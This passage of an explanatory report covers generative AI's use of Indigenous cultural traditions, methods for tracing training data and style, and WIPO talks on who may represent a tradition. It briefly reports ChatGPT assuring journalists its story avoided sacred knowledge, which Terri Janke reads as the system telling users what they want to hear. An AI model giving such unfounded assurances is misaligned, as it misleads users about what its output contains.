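# Generative AI and the Protection of Community-Owned Cultural Traditions

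## Community-owned traditions and what generative models do with them

Traditional cultural expressions are the songs, dances, designs, stories, crafts and rituals through which a community expresses its inherited culture. Many have no single author. A clan, a village or a whole people keeps them and decides, under its own rules, who may perform, make or see them. Generative AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, can now produce pictures, music and text in the style of these traditions for anyone who types a request. Tradition-holders, the people who keep a tradition and have responsibilities for it under their own rules, have mostly had no say in this, and copyright is poorly suited to their situation.

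*Calls to protect Indigenous intellectual property from AI 'cultural theft'* (Vyver and Jash, 2025) describes a test by two journalists at ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, in August 2025. They asked a free ChatGPT account for an Aboriginal "Dreamtime story artwork" about Ngunnawal country, the land on which Australia's federal parliament sits. In less than a minute, it produced a dot painting of two goannas, which are large lizards. The Ngunnawal elder Jude Barlow told the journalists that none of her people's art is dot painting. ChatGPT also wrote a story to go with the picture and named the goannas Buru and Yarra, which Barlow translated as "kangaroo" and "goodbye". Midjourney produced convincing desert-style canvases without any warning.

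The journalists also found several sellers on the marketplace Etsy openly using AI to make "Aboriginal" pieces, which Etsy's rules allow, and hundreds more pieces on Adobe Stock, a library of images for commercial use. Nobody could tell how many of these pieces First Nations people had made. The journalists tried only a handful of prompts, which is not a systematic study, and newer models have since replaced those of 2025. The market remains, however. In June 2026, Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026) counted dozens of free generators that quickly produce formline, the design tradition of many Indigenous peoples on the Pacific coast of Canada and the United States.

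### What makes a tradition community-owned

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) describes traditional cultural expressions as part of a community's identity and heritage, which each generation hands on to the next. One example is formline, named for the line that connects everything in a drawing. Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old artist from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, learned it from her older sister Bayja, according to Ha-Shilth-Sa. Both sisters draw original designs, but no one person invented formline.

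Communities inherit their traditions along with customary law, their own rules on who may perform, make, see or share something. Some songs belong to one ceremony or to one group of singers. Guenzler (2025) points out in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* that traditional body markings are specific to particular groups. A pattern that looks like decoration to an outsider may therefore identify its wearer to insiders.

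Other parts of these traditions are sacred. The Wandjina, a creation spirit associated with rain, appears in rock shelters in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. In 2025, several Facebook pages shared a picture of a towering cliff painting and called it ancient Wandjina art. The picture was fake and apparently AI-made. In *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*, Dirga (2025) asked people who know real Wandjina art about it. The archaeologist Sven Ouzman explained that, for its custodians, a Wandjina is an ancestral being present on or in the rock, not an image.

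"Ownership" is a rough word for a community's relationship to its traditions. Māori speak of *kaitiaki*, guardians, and of *taonga* works, the treasured works in their care. Tuffery Huria's *AI, IP, and Indigenous Rights* lists, among the themes of Wai 262, a major Māori claim about culture and intellectual property, that New Zealand law should accommodate the relationship between kaitiaki and taonga works. A guardian has duties and may have no right to sell the work. An individual artist may own the copyright in her painting while the design on it remains her clan's, and she needs the clan's permission to paint it.

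Copyright gives a work's author control over copying for a limited term, which in Australia usually runs for the author's life plus 70 years. Many countries also require the work to be fixed in a lasting form, such as a manuscript or a recording. When the term ends, the work enters the public domain, where anyone may use it. But a song that a people has sung for three centuries has no known author from whose death the term could be counted, and it may exist only in performance. If a visiting researcher taped it in 1975, the researcher or an archive probably holds the rights in the tape, and the singers' community may hold none. Copyright also does not cover a style, however old or distinctive.

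Australians use the term Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) for Indigenous knowledge, expressions and heritage as a whole. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026) notes that Australian law does not recognise ICIP as a right in itself. Existing rights do cover some parts of it.

### How a model picks up a style

A generative model begins as a very large set of numbers, its weights, with random values. To build an image generator, developers gather a training set, the collection from which the model learns: here, pictures with captions, mostly off the web. One common method then goes like this:

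1. A program takes a picture and partly buries it in random noise.
2. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption, and predicts which part is noise.
3. The program measures the error and nudges the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller.
4. The program repeats this with other pictures, an enormous number of times.

When a user enters a prompt, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, moving towards whatever its weights connect with the words of the prompt. Many music generators instead cut recordings into short coded fragments and learn to predict the next fragment from the ones before, though training adjusts their weights in the same way.

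A model's weights can hold what many training pictures have in common, for instance that ochre dots and concentric circles tend to accompany the word "Aboriginal", but training does not store the pictures themselves. A four-gigabyte model trained on two billion pictures would have two bytes for each, enough for two letters of plain text. A model can therefore produce a style without storing a copy of any painting in that style.

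The arithmetic is only an average, however. If the same picture appears hundreds of times in the training set, the weights may hold enough information to reproduce it closely. Some models produce material nearly identical to a copyrighted original, according to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026). Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small collection, makes close reproduction more likely because it repeatedly uses the same few works. Only tests on a particular model can show whether it reproduces works this closely.

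The same mechanics probably explain the Ngunnawal goannas. Dot paintings dominate what the web labels as Aboriginal art, and Ngunnawal work is scarce there, so the request for Ngunnawal art produced dot painting. Barlow gave Vyver and Jash much the same explanation, that the picture drew on the generic Aboriginal art that is popular today. She added that her people hand down much of their culture by word of mouth, which web crawlers cannot collect. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that what is absent from the data stays invisible to the system. Keeping a story off the internet therefore protects it from copying but also makes a model more likely to get the tradition-holders' culture wrong.

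### Four uses of a tradition

People who object to "AI stealing culture" may mean different things. A remedy for one use can do nothing about another, so four uses need separate treatment. The examples below are invented, except for the goannas and the Wandjina picture.

| Use | In music | In visual art |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying recordings or images into a training set | A company downloads an archive's field recordings of ceremonial songs to train a music generator | A company downloads captioned photographs of bark paintings from gallery websites |
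| 2. Output that imitates a tradition's style but no particular work | A user asks for a Māori chant and gets a new melody that matches no known song | ChatGPT draws two goannas in dots |
| 3. Output that reproduces a particular song, design or sacred element | A generated track repeats the words and tune of a song that only certain singers may perform | A generated T-shirt print repeats one clan's body design |
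| 4. Presenting output as the community's own work | An uploader releases generated chants under the name of a real village choir | Facebook pages present a generated figure as ancient Wandjina rock art |

One product can involve all four, but they can also occur separately, as the Wandjina picture shows. Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist, told Dirga that nothing about the design represented her people's paintings, and that it had too many fingers and lacked the halo that stands for rain clouds. So the picture did not reproduce a sacred image, but it caused offence by attaching a sacred being's name to something else. A rule against false claims of origin might have covered this, but a rule against copying would not.

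The goanna story is closer to appropriation. Its plot imitated a genre, but Buru and Yarra were real Ngunnawal words, from a vocabulary the community had painstakingly reconstructed after government policies badly damaged the language.

### Consent, attribution and benefit-sharing

Tradition-holders who complain about these uses do not all want the same thing. Three demands recur.

Consent means that the community decides beforehand whether the use happens. The full version is free, prior and informed consent, which means agreement given without pressure, before the use, and with knowledge of what the use will be. The lawyer Terri Janke, an authority on ICIP, was describing this when she told Vyver and Jash that the "very first step" is for First Nations people to say who reproduces the culture. Attribution means naming the community from which an expression comes. Benefit-sharing means giving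 tradition-holders a fair share of the money or other gains.

A remedy can provide consent, compensation or attribution without providing the others. For example, a levy on AI companies could pay communities that were never asked for permission, and a museum could obtain consent but pay nothing. Attribution alone can make matters worse, since crediting the Ngunnawal for a dot painting would spread the mistaken idea that the style is theirs. Attribution also differs from disclosing that AI made a picture. Bayja Morgan-Banke told Ha-Shilth-Sa that failing to disclose AI use should be illegal. Disclosure would warn the buyer, but it would not name or pay the peoples whose tradition the picture imitates. Her sister Koyah wants compensation when AI replicates an artist's work.

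EconoTimes reports that 73 per cent of the more than 890 Australian visual artists surveyed by the artists' body NAVA in July 2025 supported compensation for the use of their work in AI training. NAVA also asks for opt-in consent and attribution. The survey covered visual artists in general, so it does not show what a community would accept for a design that no individual may license.

### Reported harms, and what some tradition-holders hope for

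The evidence is strongest for false representation, because anyone can look at the output. Examples include the Ngunnawal and Wandjina cases and pictures Guenzler found on Adobe Stock, which show supposed Indigenous Australians wearing random markings with no clan significance. When Leaver (2025) asked ChatGPT, running the then-new GPT-5, to draw "an Australian's house", it drew a red-brick suburban home; for "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a hut with a fire outside. AI images can also replace real people. Native News Online's *Indigenous Artist Donita Large Speaks Out* describes how a news item used an AI-generated image instead of the singer's likeness, without her knowledge or consent.

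Burgu called the misuse of the Wandjina disrespectful and upsetting, and Ouzman described very real distress among Worroran people. Experts identified the fake image partly by its extra fingers. Newer image generators make that mistake less often, so future fakes may take longer to expose.

Generative AI can also harm artists when people mistake their own work for its output. Viewers have assumed that AI made the digital artist Casey Koyczan's animations, and Up Here, a magazine from northern Canada, reports that Koyczan and others have had to defend their work against this accusation.

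Lost sales are plausible, but the evidence for them is much thinner. Competing goods do exist. In January 2024, the Australian news site Crikey found dozens of AI-made "Indigenous" images on each of Adobe's and Shutterstock's stock sites. But nobody seems to have measured how many buyers would otherwise have bought from a First Nations artist. The usual figures come from Australia's Productivity Commission and cover 2019–20, before the current generators. They put sales of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and crafts at A$250 million or more, and spending on products by non-Indigenous makers at up to A$54 million. As EconoTimes points out, these figures do not measure losses from AI, but they do show that the fake trade was large before AI made it cheaper to supply. Bayja Morgan-Banke's account of AI taking jobs from an already small pool is worth taking seriously as testimony from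 inside the trade, but it does not establish how many jobs have been lost.

So far, the exposure of sacred material is mainly a fear. Charlton, drawing on Janke's work, writes of the *potential* for models to share secret or sensitive knowledge stripped of its context. The fear is reasonable, since old archives and books hold material that communities never agreed to publish, and disclosure can't be undone. In the ABC test, ChatGPT assured the journalists that its story avoided sacred knowledge. That assurance is worth little because it was also generated text, and Janke's reading was that the system gives users what it predicts they want to hear.

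Loss of control is partly documented. ChatGPT put Ngunnawal words into its goanna story, and Barlow told Vyver and Jash that it did so without her people's consent. Creators also feared losing control when Australia's Productivity Commission floated an exception to the Copyright Act that would let companies train models without the usual permissions. ABC News reported a backlash from the creative and media industries, and the government has ruled out such an exception, according to EconoTimes. The public record is weaker on what developers have already copied for training. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026) refers to songs that developers "allegedly" used without the artists' consent, and Husband's *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (2026) reports alarm among Indigenous artists and intellectual property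 experts. The Wire's *AI risks Indigenous cultural appropriation* covers a music-industry report in which 89 per cent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander songwriters feared cultural appropriation. That figure is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often appropriation occurs.

Some of the same people also see potential benefits. Janke (2025), in *AI Got No Dreaming*, says that AI can preserve languages, share stories and connect generations if safeguards are in place. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, accept that appropriation and flattening are real risks, but object to the assumption they find behind much of the debate that Aboriginal cultures must be static because they are ancient. Woolagoodja belongs to one of these cultures, as a Dambimangari Traditional Owner from the Kimberley.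 Kriebitz and colleagues likewise point to translation models for endangered languages.

These benefits are mostly hopes too, and pursuing them creates a practical difficulty. To build a language tool, a community has to record its speakers and gather the recordings in one place, which creates the kind of collection an outside developer would most want to copy.

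## Finding out what a model has taken from a tradition

Suppose a village choir hears a generated track that sounds very much like one of its own songs. The choir wants to know whether a company copied its recordings, but it has only the output, and the company holds the training set. The strongest evidence would be a record of what went into the training set. The next strongest is near-copies in the output, then measured similarity of style, then the blind judgement of people who know the tradition. The weaker evidence is easier to get. The Ngunnawal and Wandjina complaints both relied on what knowledgeable people saw in a picture.

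### Searching the training set

The training data of early image generators is fairly easy to trace. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, on datasets from the German non-profit LAION. These datasets are public lists of billions of image web addresses, each paired with the image's caption. A claimant can search them for a people's name or the address of a community archive.

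Searching captions by name returns some irrelevant pictures and misses some relevant ones. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) searched LAION's captions for art styles and well-known people. On average, only 60 per cent of the pictures they found showed what the caption mentioned, and they removed the rest by comparing each picture with up to ten verified examples. Missed pictures are harder to fix, because a search for bark paintings will never find a photo of one captioned "our trip to Darwin".

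Searching the list for the archive's web address avoids both problems. If the developer has said that it trained on the list, a hit is about the best available evidence of copying. It isn't conclusive, because developers filter such lists before training and some links are dead by the time they download the pictures. A hit also doesn't show that the pictures affected any output.

This route is mostly closed for newer models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their data. The 2024 information sheet for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Synthetic data is the output of other models. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a developer trains one model on another's output,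 nobody can trace the people whose work made that output possible.

A dataset's documentation does not prove that its contents were used with permission. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets that found miscategorised licences in over half of cases and no attribution information in more than 70 per cent of the datasets. A dataset could therefore list an archive's recordings under a free licence that the archive never granted.

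Disclosure laws are of limited help. The European Union's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks them to name large public datasets and the top 10 per cent of website domains they scraped themselves, ranked by amount of content taken. Smaller firms may list fewer domains. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California has required a high-level summary since January 2026, which must include whether the data is under copyright or entirely in the public domain.

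Such a summary might show that a developer scraped a huge video site, but not which field recordings it took from it. A small community archive would probably fall below the cut-off and not appear. Neither law requires developers to say whose tradition the material belongs to, and in a Californian summary a centuries-old song may count as public domain.

### Near-copies in the output

Without a list of the training data, a claimant can try to make the model reproduce items from it. A tester prompts the model many times with titles, captions or opening lines, and a program compares the results with a collection of known works. This tests for memorisation, the replication of one particular training item. Verma and colleagues distinguish memorisation from imitation, where a style or a face is recognisable under many different prompts but the model does not reproduce any single picture.

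A near-copy is strong evidence that a model was trained on a particular work because it repeats the work's arbitrary details. Two painters might both put a turtle in the middle of the bark, but the ochre won't crack in the same eleven places. If forty choirs have recorded a song, a generated track with the same words and tune shows that the model was trained on some version of it, perhaps a cover. If the track also repeats one singer's slip, or the dog barking behind her on a 1975 tape, it points to that tape or a copy of it.

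Automatic comparison is harder for music than for pictures, because two tracks can share a rhythm and differ in melody, harmony and timbre. A near-copy also may not show whether the model was trained on the original. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, recount how the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify in January 2026. Somebody had derived them from her YouTube videos and uploaded them under her name. Some generators accept a recording as a starting point, so covers like these can be made even if the originals weren't in the training set. They can still be good evidence of reproduction and false presentation.

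Failing to find a near-copy of a recording is only weak evidence that the model didn't learn from it. The model may have learned from the recording without being able to reproduce it, or the tester may have missed the right prompt.

### Measuring style in pictures

Most generated pictures copy no particular work, so researchers measure how close they are to a tradition in style. An encoder, a neural network built for comparison, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that gives its position in a space where similar pictures should be close together. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

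General-purpose encoders represent images largely by subject, so a photographed goanna and a painted one may land close together. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) built contrastive style descriptors (CSD) to capture style instead. They gathered 511,921 images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. Training moved the encoder's embeddings of two pictures closer together if the pictures shared a tag and further apart if they didn't. They also trained the encoder to match flipped, rotated and resized versions of the same picture, but avoided blurring or colour changes because these would alter the style.

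The researchers then prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the style of 96 artists and compared the results with the average embedding of each artist's real work. They suggested that a similarity score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. Images in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, and the researchers learned afterwards that the developer had reportedly excluded his work from the training data.

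That was encouraging, but the thresholds don't hold up well. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked whether CSD can tell real artists apart in the first place, using 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. For each artist, the check is a subtraction:

*gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − median similarity to the works of the closest other artist*

The gap is negative when an artist's works are closer to another artist's works than to each other, as happened for 20 of the 89 artists. The works of the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan scored 0.289 against each other and 0.319 against those of his contemporary Ivan Shishkin.

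The same problem occurred with generated pictures. Frochte prompted four image generators for work in the style of eight artists. CSD ranked the right artist first for 88 of 95 pictures in the style of the four artists with a large positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 in the style of the four with a negative gap. It matched most of the pictures in the style of the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai to another Japanese artist, Sharaku.

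The score therefore often identifies the tradition correctly but not the individual artist. That may be enough when a whole community owns the style, but the score can still confuse a clan's designs with its neighbours' if they differ only in certain details, much as it does with Levitan and Shishkin. Technique can also mislead. All of Frochte's reference works by Goya were etchings, and when the prompts asked for etchings without mentioning Goya, all 18 results still scored closest to him. A high score against a set of bark paintings might likewise show little more than that the image looks like a bark painting.

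A claimant who wants to use CSD should therefore run the gap test first, with works from neighbouring communities in the comparison. A few scans won't be enough, because even with ten works per artist, the gap was negative for 19 to 28 per cent of artists across three collections. The test collection also started from a list dominated by the Western canon, so CSD may not work as well on formline.

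Even a perfect style score would measure only resemblance, but Verma and colleagues offer an indirect way to estimate how many pictures of a style a model trained on. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 pictures for each of several hundred art styles and faces, then compared the quality of imitation with the number of relevant training pictures. The models began to imitate a style or face reliably once they had trained on somewhere between 200 and 600 pictures of it. A general model that imitates a style well has therefore probably trained on hundreds of examples. This estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude, because it comes from old models and assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns. The examples might also be souvenirs made by outsiders rather than the community's own work.

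### Tracing generated music to its sources

Training-data attribution aims to identify which recordings shaped an output. The ideal experiment is to remove one recording, retrain the model and measure how much less likely it becomes to produce that output. Doing this for a million recordings would take a million training runs, so researchers estimate the result. One method compares each training clip's effect on the model's weights with the effect the generated track would have if it were a training clip. The more similar the two effects, the higher the clip's influence score. Another method makes the model "unlearn" the output and measures how its errors on each training song change. *Towards Blind Data Cleaning* (2025) uses a version of this second method to find bad recordings in a training set.

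Earlier studies had found an awkward pattern: a few clips come out on top for almost every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, examined this in four open music models, which they fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second clips. They generated 480 tracks and split each clip's score for each track into three parts:

*score = global part + group part + specific part*

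A clip's score for a track has three parts. The global part is the clip's average score over all 480 tracks, the group part is what the clip adds for a cluster of tracks with similar scores, and the specific part is what remains for that one track. Depending on the model and method, the global part made up between 1.4 and 65 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 0.2 per cent expected by chance. A village recording with a high score may therefore matter to everything the model produces rather than to the disputed track in particular. Anyone using such scores to divide money faces the same difficulty.

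To test the scores, the researchers removed the 3,000 highest-scoring clips and fine-tuned the models again. For all three parts of the score, this made the affected tracks less probable than removing 3,000 random clips did. The scores therefore detect the real influence of thousands of clips together, but the test can't show that a particular song made the difference. Influence followed genre only loosely. Two tracks from the same cluster shared a genre at most 20 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance, so recordings that sound nothing like a generated chant may still have influenced it considerably.

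In *ARIA*, Han and colleagues tested the accuracy of these estimates on a model of piano music for which the results of actual retraining were available. The best of four methods had a correlation of 0.32 with those results, and the others 0.15 or less. Searching for recordings with similar audio embeddings takes less computation, but it only finds recordings that the encoder represents as similar.

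These attribution methods require both the model's weights and its training recordings, so an outsider can't run them on a closed commercial generator. A claimant would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

### Blind judgement, with a worked example

Software is also a poor substitute for tradition-holders, who can notice musical features that it misses. *UniVerse* (2026) finds that models built to analyse audio are biased towards genres such as pop and rock, miss the microtonal scales and characteristic rhythms of folk traditions, and rely too heavily on the accompanying text.

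In a blind test, an organiser mixes generated pieces with genuine ones, hides which is which and asks each judge separately what they recognise. Otherwise, a judge who expects theft may be too ready to find it. The choice of judges also matters a great deal. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i to design tools for checking AI output. The paper concludes that checking should be a community process and that the first step is to determine who should take part. The educators also wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, which is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. A blind test can't do this, because it shows only that people with the right knowledge recognise the tradition, not how it got into the model.

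In a hypothetical case, a community suspects that an image generator has learned a spiral motif from its woven mats. The community's adviser writes 200 prompts that name the tradition and 200 neutral prompts with the same subjects, such as "a woven mat on a wall". Judges who can't see the prompts find the motif in 84 of the 200 pictures from prompts that name the tradition, and in 6 of the 200 from neutral prompts.

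The rates are 84/200 = 42 per cent and 6/200 = 3 per cent, a difference of 39 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 32 to 46). If the name made no difference, the best estimate for both sets would be 90/400 = 22.5 per cent, and the difference would have a standard error of about 4.2 points. The observed difference is more than nine times that, so chance is not a serious explanation. The 3 per cent rate also rules out the objection that the generator puts spirals on everything.

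The test shows that the tradition's name makes the generator produce the motif. If the generator works from its weights alone, it must have learned the connection in training. Some services search the web before generating an image, so the adviser should switch that off or test a version without it.

The test doesn't identify a source. The developer may have copied the community's photo archive, shopping sites full of factory-made mats, or a tourist's holiday album. Any of these could produce a rate of 42 per cent, so the rate isn't evidence for one over another. Running a thousand more prompts would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't help identify the source.

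An error unique to one source could help identify where the model's material came from. Suppose a 1962 museum catalogue printed the spiral in reverse, and no weaver has ever made it that way. If 30 of the 84 spirals were reversed, the likely source would be the catalogue or something copied from it. Communities that know their archives well are well placed to find such errors.

### How much traditional material the training sets hold

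In the best-known count, *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) reviewed 152 papers that introduced music datasets, with more than a million hours of music in total. It put the Global South's share at 14.6 per cent and found 27.5 hours of African music, against more than 6,100 hours of European music. However, the hours it lists by region add up to only about 11,500, so the regional shares describe a small part of the million. The count also covers only research datasets, so it can't show what commercial developers hold.

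Later work has mostly studied what models generate. In *Bias beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) used the commercial services Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion to generate 73,792 tracks based on the profiles of artists from 79 countries. They then compared the tracks' embeddings with those of real recordings. The match was poorest for Africa and for southern and western Asia. For five of the six most difficult regional genres, Mureka's tracks were closer to real pop and rock than to real recordings of the genre.

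This result is consistent with sparse training data but doesn't measure how much there was, and the comparison method is also questionable. *Missing Melodies* reports that PANNs, one of the three encoders used in the comparison, learned from clips of which 68 per cent contained guitar, piano or drums and fewer than 3 per cent contained sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes. The four services have released newer versions since the comparison.

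*MazzikaAI* (2026) reports similar results. It gave a music generator detailed written instructions for Arabic maqam, a system of melodic modes that includes notes between those of a piano. The instructions moved significantly more of the melody off the piano's notes, but the generator slid towards the quarter-tone without settling on it. *Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that distorted ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, make musicians distrust such systems.

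Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 training images for Van Gogh. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for bark painting or formline. Model outputs suggest that the data on such traditions is thin or badly labelled. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports on nine workshops with more than 200 participants, many of them artists. Requests for Mughal miniatures, a tradition of finely detailed Indian court painting, often produced a generic "Indian royal court" with a symmetrical palace and decorative clothes. When participants then fine-tuned models on pictures they had chosen, the results came closer to the traditions they had in mind.

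Tradition-holders face an unpleasant choice between a model with little data on their tradition, which produces stereotypes like the Ngunnawal goannas, and a model with plenty of data, which can imitate the tradition well enough to compete with the people who keep it.

The more closely a model's output imitates a community's tradition, the better the evidence that the community's work was copied. A caricature gives the community an obvious complaint about misrepresentation but little evidence of copying.

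### Small style models leave clearer traces

The easiest cases are models fine-tuned to imitate one style. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a handful of images can be enough for this training. People share these files on sites such as Civitai, often with a title, sample pictures and a trigger word that switches the style on.

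An add-on also allows a much cleaner experiment. A tester can run the same prompt with the same random starting noise, once with the add-on and once without, so any difference comes from the add-on. If the spiral appears only when the add-on is active, its maker probably trained it on pictures with the spiral. There may be only 20 such pictures, so a claimant can compare the output with every likely candidate, whereas a general model has billions of candidates.

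The file may contain a record of its training. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to find models made for child abuse imagery, also surveyed the descriptions and metadata of 63,288 shared image add-ons of all kinds. Fewer than a quarter had detailed training metadata. Another 45 per cent came from software that records only the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also write misleading descriptions, so an add-on may have been trained on a tradition even if its metadata and description don't name it.

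Style scores are unreliable for small models too. Frochte trained add-ons on Levitan, Kyōsai and the British painter Frederic Leighton, and at least 85 per cent of the pictures for each scored closer to another artist. Comparing pictures made with and without the add-on is more useful, and so is the metadata where it exists. A claimant should download the file and save its page before complaining, because the uploader can delete both.

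## Deciding who may speak for a tradition

A choir that can prove a company copied its recordings of a song must still show that it has standing, meaning the right to bring the claim. The company can reply that the choir performs the song but didn't compose it, that two neighbouring villages also sing it, and that nobody chose the choir to represent them. A developer acting in good faith also needs to know who represents the community, because a licence for the song must be signed by someone who can bind the other members. If the wrong person signs, the developer has paid for an invalid licence, and the people it should have asked have a new grievance.

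Whichever remedy a community tries, it has to settle who holds the tradition, who may grant or refuse its use, and who receives the money. A lawsuit needs a claimant, a levy needs a payee, and even a credit line needs someone who can confirm the name. The answers may differ. For example, a clan may hold a song, while two senior singers decide who performs it and the village school receives the fee. Whoever has a bank account tends to decide all three questions if nobody separates them.

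### Five possible representatives

Customary authorities are the elders, clan leaders or ritual specialists whom a community's own rules put in charge. They usually know best what outsiders may use, and they can spot mistakes such as the Ngunnawal dot painting at once. But outsiders may struggle to identify them, and several people may share the authority. In the Yolngu clans of northern Australia, the owners of a design commonly share control over it with managers whose mothers came from the clan, so one elder's signature may not be enough. Judges can work with such rules once they hear evidence of them, as an Australian court did in the *Bulun Bulun* case of 1998, but a company's licensing department may not take the trouble to learn them.

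An elected council is much easier to find. It can sue, sign contracts and hold money, and voters can remove it. But people mostly elect councils to run housing, land and schools, and that mandate doesn't automatically cover ceremonial songs. The Hopi of Arizona have had an elected tribal council since the 1930s, and some of their villages have long declined to send representatives to it. The council's permission to use a ceremonial song from one of those villages would carry little authority there.

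In a trust, trustees hold rights or money and must use them for other people's benefit. The founding deed can rule out licences for ceremonial songs and send the income from other songs to language classes. If the trustees break those terms, the beneficiaries can take them to court. But lawyers cost money, and a deed written in 2026 may no longer suit the community in 2050. Someone also has to choose the trustees, so the community must still decide who may speak for the tradition.

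An artists' association knows the market and can act quickly. It can license its members' copyrights and pass on the fees. But its members are mostly people who sell art, and they may be more willing to license than ritual specialists who don't. The association also can't license a clan's design just because one member painted it.

The state has courts, a budget and some influence with large AI companies, and it can act for a tradition that has no organisation at all. Ghana's copyright act vests folklore rights in the president, in trust for the people. But a government may keep the money or use the tradition for its own ends. It may also have damaged the tradition itself. The Ngunnawal had to reconstruct their vocabulary because of government policies, and they might reasonably object if a ministry now licensed it.

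Laine Fisher of New Zealand chairs the WIPO committee that is drafting an international agreement on traditional cultural expressions. Fisher (2026), in *Chair's Notes following IGC 52*, argues for clearly distinguishing the beneficiaries, who hold the rights, from whoever administers them. In many regions, states already administer such rights at a community's request, to spare it the work, and trusts or museums may act as custodians. The committee's draft, WIPO's *The Protection of Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2025), contains two versions of the rule on who administers the rights. In the first, a state may appoint an authority that consults the beneficiaries closely "where applicable", so a ministry could license a clan's design even after hearing the clan's objection. In the second, the authority needs the beneficiaries' explicit consent or must act together with them.

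For sacred or restricted material, it is probably best for customary authorities to make the decisions, a trust or council to sign agreements and hold the money, and the state to enforce the agreements. This takes time and requires several bodies to agree to take part. A company that wants recordings from many traditions will press to deal with a single body, most likely a ministry or a large association, which would have less connection to the singers than the other candidates.

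### The dispute over beneficiaries

Governments can't agree on whom the WIPO agreement should benefit. Åhrén's slides, *WIPO Indigenous Panel* (2012), already listed two options, either Indigenous Peoples and local communities only, or those groups plus others such as families, individuals or states.

According to Fisher, in March 2026 some governments wanted the agreement to name only Indigenous Peoples and local communities. They feared that a longer list would oblige them to give other groups and institutions the same standing, which would add administrative work and might conflict with their constitutions. Other governments found that these two terms didn't match how their countries describe the communities that hold traditions. They wanted to define the holders in national law, because an international definition might cover too few groups or too many.

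The 2025 WIPO draft has two versions of its list of beneficiaries, one for each side of the debate. The narrow version covers Indigenous Peoples and local communities, and the wider one adds that a state may specify "other beneficiaries who create traditional cultural expressions". The European Union complained at the committee's December 2024 session that nobody had explained who these others would be, according to the transcript that Izquierdo and McGee published.

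Fisher thinks the two camps can compromise if the agreement sets outer limits and leaves states some freedom within them. For example, the committee could define holders partly by their link to the expression, or by customary and national law. This would reassure governments that fear too long a list. It would do less for a minority that its government prefers to leave out, since the wider version permits states to add groups but doesn't require them to.

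A second dispute concerns the word "Peoples" in the draft's phrase "Indigenous [Peoples]", where the square brackets mark text that governments haven't agreed. The word matters because international law gives *peoples* a right to self-determination. In *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*, Namboodiri (2026) reports that the Indigenous Caucus was disappointed that the brackets remained after the March session. Fisher considers the matter almost settled, with one state still looking for wording it can accept. Namboodiri wrote for an advocacy group that blames developed countries for the delay, and Fisher, as chair, has reasons to sound hopeful, but neither reports any agreed change to the text in March. The committee agreed on changes to its drafts in September 2026, including new wording on objectives, according to South Centre's *Traditional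 Knowledge (TK)*, so the 2025 wording on beneficiaries may not be the latest.

The negotiations also have a representation problem. States decide what goes into the agreement, and Indigenous representatives attend as observers. A voluntary fund is meant to pay for their travel, but it had run out of money, and Namboodiri reports that donations covered only two representatives in March. A Brazilian Indigenous organisation told the meeting that its legitimacy depended on dialogue with Indigenous Peoples and "not speaking of us behind our backs".

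### New work by members of a community

Fisher also asked the committee how to tell whether a new work belongs to its individual maker or to the community.

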